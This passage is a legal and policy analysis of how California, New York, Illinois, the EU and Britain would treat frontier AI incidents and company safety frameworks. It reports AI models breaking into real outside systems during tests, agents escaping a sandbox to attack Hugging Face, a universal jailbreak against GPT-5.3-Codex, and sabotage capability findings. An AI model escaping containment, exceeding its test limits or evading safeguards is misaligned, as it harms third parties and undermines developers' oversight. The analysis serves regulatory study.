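In the three states, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The category for catastrophic harm does not apply, even if the loss exceeds $1 billion, because it requires the model itself to act, such as by attacking a computer system, and here only the human thieves acted. If the model had copied itself out of the company's systems, officials could argue that it was "evading the control" of its developer. They would then have to decide whether a copied file is lost property, and the law does not allow them to count a fall in the company's share value.

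SB 53's injury requirement was a choice, since SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a wider definition. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill covered the theft of weights whenever this "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 also has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which only helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection. Under that definition, given in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, theft of weights also counts if it leads to "damage to, or loss of, property". An employee might therefore be protected because her job is to prevent thefts that her employer has no duty to report.

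The legal position changes if someone is hurt. Suppose the thieves use the model to sabotage a chemical plant, a worker suffers serious burns, and the developer learns on 20 March that its stolen model caused the injury.

| | Report due after the theft (1 March) | Report due after the injury (20 March) |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Code signatory | 6 March | 4 April |
| California | None | 4 April |
| New York | None | 23 March |
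| Illinois | None | 23 March |

If the thieves are likely to strike again and more people could die, all three states give the developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Most of this table follows directly from the wording, but causation is the main point that requires judgement. Under the state laws, the theft must have "resulted in" the injury. If the attackers could have done the same damage with a freely available model, New York might decide that the theft did not result in the injury, even if Illinois decided that it did. Article 3 uses the looser phrase "directly or indirectly leads to", so the AI Office would probably find the link more easily.

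New York could also close the gap without new legislation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. A developer might object that the office cannot use this power to rewrite the statutory definition, and nobody has tested that objection. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident."

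The Seoul commitments give the least guidance on reporting stolen weights. Their signatories promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, but they did not promise to report a theft to anyone by a certain date. The Korean Act requires a system for responding to incidents, so a Korean official might reasonably ask how the developer had responded. The Chinese guidance creates no duty to report. Ordinary laws on hacking and data breaches may still require a report in any of these places.

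### Claude models in real systems

The second case consists of four actual incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026. Its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

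The classifications below are inferences from the legal texts, not official rulings. California's law and the EU's duties already applied when Anthropic disclosed the incidents, but reporting in New York and Illinois does not begin until January 2027. Because those two states use the same four categories as California, they should classify a similar incident next year the same way, and if it qualified, the reporting deadline would be shorter.

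The episodes probably would not qualify. Nobody stole the models' weights. Officials could plausibly call the episodes a "loss of control", since the models acted where nobody intended, but that category also requires death or bodily injury. A third category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It does not apply if Anthropic is right that the models concealed nothing. In that case, Anthropic would not need the law's exception for deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception might not cover these tests anyway, because they were designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

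The remaining category, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", can be read in two ways. The definition of catastrophic risk covers several kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. On a narrow reading, the risk materialises only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. On a broad reading, it materialises when a model that could have caused harm on that scale carries out the dangerous conduct, and any resulting harm is reportable.

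The broad reading has some support, because the legislature wrote "harm resulting from" a risk when it could have written "catastrophic harm", and SB 53 provides that courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. But the narrow reading fits the rest of the list better. If any harm were enough, a model that evaded its developer's control and damaged a few computers could count as a critical safety incident. The separate category for loss of control, which expressly requires death or injury, would then add little. California's attorney general could still adopt the broad reading and the Illinois attorney general the narrow one. That would be a true difference in interpretation, because the relevant words are the same in both states.

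Even on the broad reading, California would have to show that these incidents carried a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. That depends on what the models could reach and how far they would have gone, which technical experts are better placed to judge than lawyers.

Anthropic has signed the EU Code, and a break-in by a model fits the ordinary meaning of a cybersecurity breach. The European answer therefore depends mostly on whether the breach was "serious". If it was, Anthropic had five days to report it. An official could argue that it was serious because strangers might have downloaded the malicious package, or because of the number of systems involved. Anthropic could answer that it was a brief error with limited damage. The Code does not say how bad a breach must be to count as serious, and the American thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion do not apply.

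Article 3 of the EU AI Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could rely on this exclusion to avoid the European rules if the model in the test was unreleased, but not if it was already selling the model in Europe. However, the Code's signatories accept that they should also assess and reduce risks during development. The AI Office would have to decide how this wider promise fits with the Act's narrower definition.

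Even if the Office decided that a break-in was not serious, the Code could still require signatories to reassess their frameworks, which they must do after "serious incidents and/or near misses" that probably indicate an unacceptable risk. This applies to incidents involving "their models or similar models", so Claude's behaviour could require OpenAI or Google to reassess their own frameworks. The state laws have no equivalent trigger and instead require a review once a year.

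California might also learn about such tests from the summaries that large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services, which cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. SB 53 does not define internal use. A company could argue that the term means putting a model to work, such as having it write code for the company's engineers, not testing it. The Office could reply that a model running on the company's own computers at its employees' request is in internal use, whatever the purpose.

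## One company's safety framework before several authorities

Differences between statutes matter less when officials check a developer against its own promises, because officials in Sacramento and Brussels can read the same sentence in the same safety framework. The first public dispute over such a sentence began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

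### What each authority has to decide

California's attorney general has to decide whether a developer did what it promised in its published framework. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance. New York's attorney general will face the same question from January 2027. Neither has to judge whether the promises were good, so a developer that promises little and does it has complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, calls this a low floor. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

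In Illinois, auditors assess whether a developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for some lapses. The state attorney general could still sue over a lapse the auditor thought minor, because the developer's own duty is simply to comply.

The EU's AI Office can also ask whether the framework is good enough. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, compares company policies with the EU Code in *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Under the Code, safeguards must be "appropriate" throughout a model's life, cybersecurity must be "adequate", and the remaining systemic risks must be "acceptable". According to the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must apply the same test of acceptability when they decide whether to develop, release or use a model. A developer could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still fall short of the Code because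 the promises were too weak.

No British law makes frameworks binding, so Britain's AI Security Institute can only report what it finds when it tests models, such as how well their safeguards work. If the institute thought a developer had broken its own framework, that opinion would have only the institute's expertise behind it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the second-highest level of danger in its framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's screening tests for hacking ability.

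OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table of the risks and safeguards that follow from a High rating. One of the safeguards is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", and the entry contains no exceptions. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

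The risks column describes two dangers. One is that attackers could use the model to carry out more cyberattacks. The other is that a model that also has a "Long-range Autonomy capability" might break out of the controls OpenAI uses to contain it. Long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards entry in isolation and concluded that any model with a High cyber rating needs the misalignment safeguards if OpenAI's staff use it widely. OpenAI read the entry together with the risks column and concluded that the safeguards are needed only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

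OpenAI conceded in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it released with the model, that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended the narrower meaning and promised to clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

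The plain wording favours the Midas Project, since it states no exception to what a High rating requires. But OpenAI's reading is defensible. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which ties each safeguard to a risk, and the only risk in that row that comes from a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy. A second table, which covers long-range autonomy directly, requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with that ability also has a High rating in any category. This requirement would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating were enough by itself to require those safeguards.

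The outcome probably depends on which reading is used. When OpenAI released the model, it had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's best remaining argument might be that its internal use was not "large-scale". That argument would be awkward, because OpenAI described its monitoring of that use as a "large-scale" system.

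If OpenAI's reading is accepted, the remaining question is whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. Some evidence in the system card suggests considerable autonomy. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and American government testers found it still making progress after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by the security firm Irregular. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

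The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not published a finding on the complaint since.

### One clause, several possible results

Suppose that all the laws had been in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Each authority could have reached a different result.

| Authority | What it would decide | Possible result |
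|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | What the clause requires, and whether OpenAI did it | A breach on the Midas Project's reading; on OpenAI's, it depends on how autonomous the model was |
| New York attorney general | The same, and whether the framework is detailed enough | Could fault the framework even if OpenAI followed it |
| Illinois auditor | Whether OpenAI substantially complied | Could pass OpenAI even on the Midas Project's reading |
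| EU AI Office | Whether the remaining risk was acceptable | Could find a failure even on OpenAI's reading |
| UK AI Security Institute | How well the safeguards work | A technical finding with no verdict on the promise |

In California, only a court could give a binding interpretation of the clause. In contract cases, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But they are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, and the attorney general would be asking for a penalty. OpenAI's explanation of what it meant might not help much, because the company offered it only when it released the model. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the note in the system card did not change the framework.

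New York's lawyers could also argue that a clause OpenAI itself calls ambiguous does not describe the company's practice "in detail", as their law requires. An Illinois auditor might be more lenient. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its users and restricted access to the model's most dangerous abilities, so an auditor could treat one missing safeguard as a lapse in a framework that the company had mostly followed.

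The AI Office could ask whether it was acceptable for OpenAI's staff to use the model in this way without settling what the clause means. It might decide that a company should not rely on a model's lack of autonomy if it cannot reliably test for autonomy. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly but was better at sabotage than any model it had previously evaluated. The Office could give more weight to either result. It would also have to consider whether OpenAI had followed its framework, because the Code also requires that.

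Even if California cleared OpenAI and the AI Office did not, they might not disagree about what the clause means, because the Office might never have needed to interpret it. Two authorities would read it differently if, for example, a New York court accepted the Midas Project's interpretation and a Californian court accepted OpenAI's.

British officials tested this model before its release. According to the system card, the AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a "universal jailbreak", a message that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak worked on about 78 per cent of the forbidden cybersecurity requests OpenAI supplied. In a separate campaign, testers found another six complete universal jailbreaks.

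OpenAI still concluded that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, as its framework requires before release. It reasoned that such attacks are hard to find and that its monitoring could catch people who used them. "Sufficiently" raises the same difficulty as "adequately" in the Seoul commitments. California might be satisfied that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had considered the evidence and reached the required conclusion, but the AI Office could decide the conclusion was wrong. Both could use the British result as evidence, although the institute gave no opinion on whether OpenAI kept its promise.

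### Separate documents for separate purposes

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI no longer relies on the Preparedness Framework to satisfy that law, but keeps it as the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic describes the framework as its compliance document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and later cited it as part of its answer to New York's law and the EU Code. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, may go beyond the law or differ from it, and changes on its own schedule. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic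 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

Each company has one document for several laws and another for its voluntary policy. Neither has written a separate public framework for each jurisdiction, so officials in different places have much the same text to read.

That text's legal status differs between California and the EU. In California, the *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's framework, while in the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller document that goes to the AI Office. OpenAI also makes different subsidiaries responsible, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU Code. If the AI Office found a breach and California did not, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the two had read the same sentence differently or the AI Office had relied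 on a passage that the public summary omits.

The new document also removes some disputed promises from the enforceable text. OpenAI repeats the old definition of a High cyber model almost word for word, as "Tier 2", but leaves out the list of safeguards that the Midas Project relied on. It promises "appropriate" safeguards that reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and covers internally used models only "in some cases". A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore be harder to bring under SB 53 today. Authorities can no longer enforce the missing list or disagree about it, but they may well disagree about what "appropriate" means. How detailed a framework must be is one of the early choices that will affect California's management of AI risk for years, according to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's report on putting SB 53 into practice.

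Because OpenAI combined the two regimes in one document, California's attorney general could also sue over two promises in it, which OpenAI may not have intended. In the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow, OpenAI now promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, and to keep the document "state-of-the-art", a European requirement. In such a suit, a Californian judge might have to decide what counts as an acceptable risk while the AI Office in Brussels answered the same question. The new document thus makes a true divergent reading more likely on this point.

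OpenAI's two documents also define "severe harm" differently. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the newer document, it includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, in line with California's statute. An attack that killed 500 people would clearly meet the second definition but might not meet the first.

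Even voluntary documents can have legal consequences, because a company that says it follows a voluntary policy but does not may be misleading the public. OpenAI also states in its new framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to the older one for details of how it approves releases. A lawyer could argue that this makes parts of the older document enforceable under SB 53, while OpenAI could answer that it designated only the newer one. No court has ruled on this.

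### What enforcers have done so far

As of early December 2026, no authority has publicly decided whether a developer broke its safety framework, and no two authorities have issued conflicting readings of the same framework. Enforcers have mostly gathered information, and the one large lawsuit relies on older laws.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *EU AI Act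 Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients, but dates the requests to 1 September.

By then, enforcers on both sides of the Atlantic were focused mainly on one incident. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Most of the states interested in the incident have no frontier AI law, so their attorneys general must rely on general powers.

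On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside systems. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

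The European investigation may depend on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think the exclusion puts these incidents outside the Act, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Commission might have to resolve this disagreement about the statute before it could say anything about the companies' frameworks.

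California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and says OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations.

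The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance claim does not depend on what a company has promised. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models "under strict control and with constant oversight", so a court may have to decide what that assurance meant. The state could also rely on SB 53 indirectly, because it can treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition.

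Californian officials have had other opportunities to interpret a framework. In August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it had paused some internal work (Fortune, 2026). In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Whether pausing some internal work counts as halting development is a question much like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. The next month, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be easier to judge, because an official can check whether a document exists. The attorney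 general has not announced a finding on either matter.

Two days after the lawsuit, the Governor of California published recommendations for the state to set its own baseline standards. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If legislators adopted these proposals, California could no longer clear a developer just because it had kept its own promises. State officials would also have to judge whether the developer's models were safe enough, as the AI Office already does, but against California's standards.

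## How regulators' readings can stay aligned without a common interpreter

No authority has yet published a ruling on a safety framework, so regulators still have time to avoid contradicting each other. Without a common interpreter, they can try copying, deference or contact. Copying means that one legislature enacts another's words. Deference means that an authority accepts compliance with someone else's rule or reading as compliance with its own. Contact ranges from a formal agreement between two agencies to informal links, such as a professor who advises both. So far, the American states have done a lot of copying but have rarely used deference.

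### Three states, one definition

New York's legislature originally passed a rather different law, the RAISE Act of June 2025. According to CSIS, it set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 casualties. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). CSIS adds that the cutoff was only $5 million for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Gluck notes that the Act also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

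Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026), which she signed in March, repeals the whole article and replaces it with one written mostly in California's words. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead. New York's legislators even copied California's opening finding that the state is "leading the world" in AI innovation, substituting New York for California.

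Illinois enacted the same definition of catastrophic risk in July 2026. CSIS suggests that California's law had a "lock-in effect", meaning that once a large state had passed a version without the most controversial provisions, bills elsewhere quickly moved towards it.

The three definitions match, including their exclusions. One exclusion that could matter a great deal covers risks from information that a model provides if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Suppose a model gives a beginner working instructions for making a toxin by combining steps from twenty published papers. The exclusion could be read to apply because every fact was already published, or not to apply because the ordered and corrected instructions existed nowhere else and putting them together was the expert help. The second reading seems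 better, since the definition is about "expert-level assistance" and experts also work from published papers. But the wording does not rule out the first, so the attorneys general of California and New York could interpret the same sentence differently.

American courts often presume that a legislature that copies another state's law also adopts the interpretation that state's courts have already given it. That presumption does not help here because New York and Illinois copied SB 53 before any California court had interpreted it. A later California ruling might persuade an Illinois judge but would not bind one. The international sales convention instructs judges to consider the need for uniformity, but neither California's law nor New York's contains a similar instruction.

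Both states' definitions depend on whether a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster, but the surrounding provisions could also lead judges to interpret that phrase differently. California's legislature told courts to construe SB 53 liberally. New York's did not, and it added a sentence that protects a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. If an attacker used a model to break into a badly defended power station, a New York judge might pay more attention to the attacker and the power company than a Californian judge would.

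The California, New York and Illinois laws all require a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new frontier model. In California and New York, giving the model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Illinois added "researching" to that list. A developer that lends an unreleased model to a university laboratory so that scientists can study how it works has therefore not deployed it in Illinois. In the other two states, whether the developer has deployed the model depends on whether the study counts as evaluation.

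More differences are likely, because each state will review its law separately. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's new office will include any recommended changes in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do so from 2029. None of them has to consult the others. If California raised its computing threshold as models grew and New York did not, the two laws would no longer cover the same companies.

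Copying another state's legal language aligns the wording, at least for a while. It probably also brings readings closer, because officials who are unsure what a phrase means can look at how the other state has handled it. But it doesn't align enforcement. Illinois could adopt California's definition word for word and still have an attorney general who never brings a case.

### What the deference clauses cover

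All three state laws let a developer satisfy some of its duties by following a federal standard, but none lets it do so by following European rules or another state's rules.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow to comply with the bill's section on incident reporting. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Once a developer tells the Office that it intends to follow the federal text, the state treats it as complying with the section to the extent that it follows that text. The Office must cancel the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies.

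New York's clause is nearly the same, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. Illinois's clause is much broader but much harder to use.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a federal standard | Optional | Optional | Mandatory |
| Duties the developer can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
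| What the federal standard must contain | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | As in California | Also equivalent risk reduction and independent audits |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |

Illinois officials must designate a qualifying standard, but they can't do so until one exists. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that such a standard would have to match the state's rules on incident reporting, reducing catastrophic risk and outside audits. The federal arrangement that CSIS describes as of June 2026 falls far short of this, because it only invites companies to give the government access to their models before release.

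The clauses in California and New York law that let developers report incidents under a designated federal rule do not cover safety frameworks. A developer that reports every incident this way must still publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can still sue over what a sentence in it means. The clauses would not have changed the dispute about OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

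Even for incident reporting, the clauses do not settle who interprets the federal standard. A developer that chooses the federal route but fails to meet the federal standard violates state law, so California's attorney general could sue it even if the federal agency that wrote the standard thought the developer had complied. A judge would probably give the agency's opinion some weight, but SB 53 does not make it binding. If all three states designated the same federal document, developers would have one text to follow instead of three, but three attorneys general and a federal agency would each interpret it. To align their interpretations as well, the states would have to accept the federal agency's finding that a developer had complied.

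### OpenAI's proposal for California

OpenAI wanted California to defer much further. On 11 August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant" once they had signed either a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He had in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it had already agreed to work with CAISI.

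Lehane argued that the Code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering, so a second set would only duplicate them. Lehane also said that national bodies could run tests involving secret information, which "a state simply cannot do". In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that large companies can absorb the cost of differing state rules, but young ones often cannot.

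The point about secret information is good, but it supports giving California the results of federal tests more than it supports excusing developers from California's law. An agreement with CAISI to test a model is also quite different from a duty to publish a framework and follow it. The Code is a closer match because it requires developers to do both. But under Lehane's wording, a developer would satisfy California by signing the Code, even if it then failed to do what the Code requires. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter by nomadsvagabonds, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage".

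The proposal would have prevented conflicting readings in one sense, because California would have had no reading of its own. Either the AI Office would have decided whether the developer had kept its promises, or nobody would have. SB 53, which Newsom signed seven weeks later, recognises only federal standards, and only for incident reporting.

The idea came up again in Illinois in February 2026, when Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would have protected developers from liability for mass casualties that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer could have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or made an agreement with a federal agency.

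SB 3444 set more conditions than Lehane's letter had. The developer would first have needed a safety protocol much like the one described in the bill. A federal agreement would have had to give the agency access to the developer's models and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. The bill would also have accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework, but it did not specify which official would decide what was similar. SB 315, which Illinois enacted instead, drops both the European route and the route through other states.

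### What the SEC accepted in 2007

American accounting regulators had already worked out a more careful kind of deference. Before 2007, a foreign company that used IFRS and had shares listed in the United States had to show every year how its profit and shareholders' equity would have differed under American rules, which was expensive. In December 2007 the SEC dropped this requirement for accounts that follow IFRS "as issued by the IASB", provided the company explicitly states that they do and its auditor confirms it.

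The SEC specified the IASB's version because of the EU's carve-out from IAS 39. Without that condition, an American investor could have received two sets of accounts that were both labelled IFRS but prepared under different texts. For a two-year transition period, European banks that used the carve-out could reconcile their accounts to the IASB's version instead of to American rules.

The SEC accepted a text but kept the right to interpret it. Its staff continued to review foreign companies' accounts and ask questions about them, and a company could not end the discussion by pointing out that the French regulator was satisfied. The decision aligned the wording that foreign companies had to follow and spared them from preparing much of their accounts twice, but it did not guarantee that American and European regulators would reach the same conclusion about a particular loan.

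An equivalent rule in California would accept adherence to a specified version of the EU Code and let the attorney general check whether the developer had followed it. That would be easier to defend than accepting a signature alone, but it would make divergent readings more likely, because for the first time California and the AI Office would both be interpreting the European text. They might disagree, for instance, about when a risk is "acceptable". The Code directs its signatories to follow the AI Office's guidance, but a Californian court might not follow it.

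The SEC was also relying on a text from a neutral board. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so if California had accepted the AI Office's approval of one, it would have relied entirely on how thoroughly the Office had checked it. The Code is more like an accounting standard in this respect, though developers took part in the consultations that shaped it.

### The same people in Brussels and Sacramento

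The European and American texts resemble each other partly because many of the same people worked on them. CSIS gives Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani as examples. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, prominently supported SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Shortly after the veto, he began chairing the group that worked on technical risk mitigation for the EU Code. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto.

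That document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, lists Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI among the reviewers of its draft. California's legislators then cited the group's "sound principles" in the findings at the start of SB 53. CSIS adds that state legislators coordinated with each other, that many of the same campaign groups were active on both sides of the Atlantic, and that largely the same companies lobbied in both places.

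CSIS concludes that the texts evolved together and that Europe did not simply export its rules. The 10^26 computing threshold in the state laws supports this, since it comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The CSIS analysis does not favor Europe, although one of its two authors, Laura Caroli, now advises a political group in the European Parliament.

Shared experts can spread ideas, but they have not produced shared definitions of the risks. Bengio and Bommasani could not have removed the differences alone, because elected politicians decided the scope of each law. The experts who helped draft these texts also do not enforce them. A prosecutor in Sacramento who has to decide what "adequacy" means may never have spoken to anyone who worked on the Code.

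Direct contact between enforcers would probably do more to align readings, and the state laws allow some of it. New York's office may send incident reports and summaries of developers' internal risk assessments to "other governmental entities", and the statute gives coordination with other agencies as a reason to do so. That seems broad enough to include the AI Office or California's attorney general. California's list is narrower, covering only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". An agency in New York could arguably count as a state agency, but including one in Brussels would be a stretch. The Illinois list is almost the same as California's.

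These powers cover reports about incidents and risks. An official in New York could use them to tell a colleague in California that a model had escaped its developer's control, but the statutes do not require either official to explain how they interpret "loss of control". The statutes also do not create a database like the one in which European accounting enforcers record their decisions.

The best-known formal agreements on AI are between bodies that test models. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together on testing, and that November both countries and the EU helped found an international network of such institutes. If the AI Office and an American authority had the same British test results on a model's safeguards, they would be less likely to disagree about whether the safeguards worked, but could still disagree about whether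 the developer had promised that the safeguards would work. The 2006 work plan between the SEC and its European counterparts did cover that kind of question.

American attorneys general often investigate companies jointly, and several of them backed the Iowa attorney general's August letter to OpenAI. Joint action can align enforcement, which copying and deference do not. It may also align readings, because lawyers who sign the same complaint have to agree on what they think the law means. But that agreement would cover only the states that joined the case, and their courts could still interpret the laws differently.

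### Reverse federalism

Some people want the copied state laws to become the basis of a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this "reverse federalism", in which the states first agree on a set of safeguards and Congress later adopts them for the whole country. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes building a federal framework on the state laws and making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes the company's state-by-state lobbying, which included endorsing the audit requirement in Illinois.

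CSIS has its own view of what Congress should do, but it also regards the states as test beds, so the case for this approach does not depend on OpenAI's interests. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, and later state laws left that requirement out and kept to rules closer to what the largest developers already do. Without these state laws, Congress would have to invent such rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill with the same core elements, which would also restrict state laws on AI development for three years. Governor Pritzker told reporters at the signing of the Illinois law that Congress "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

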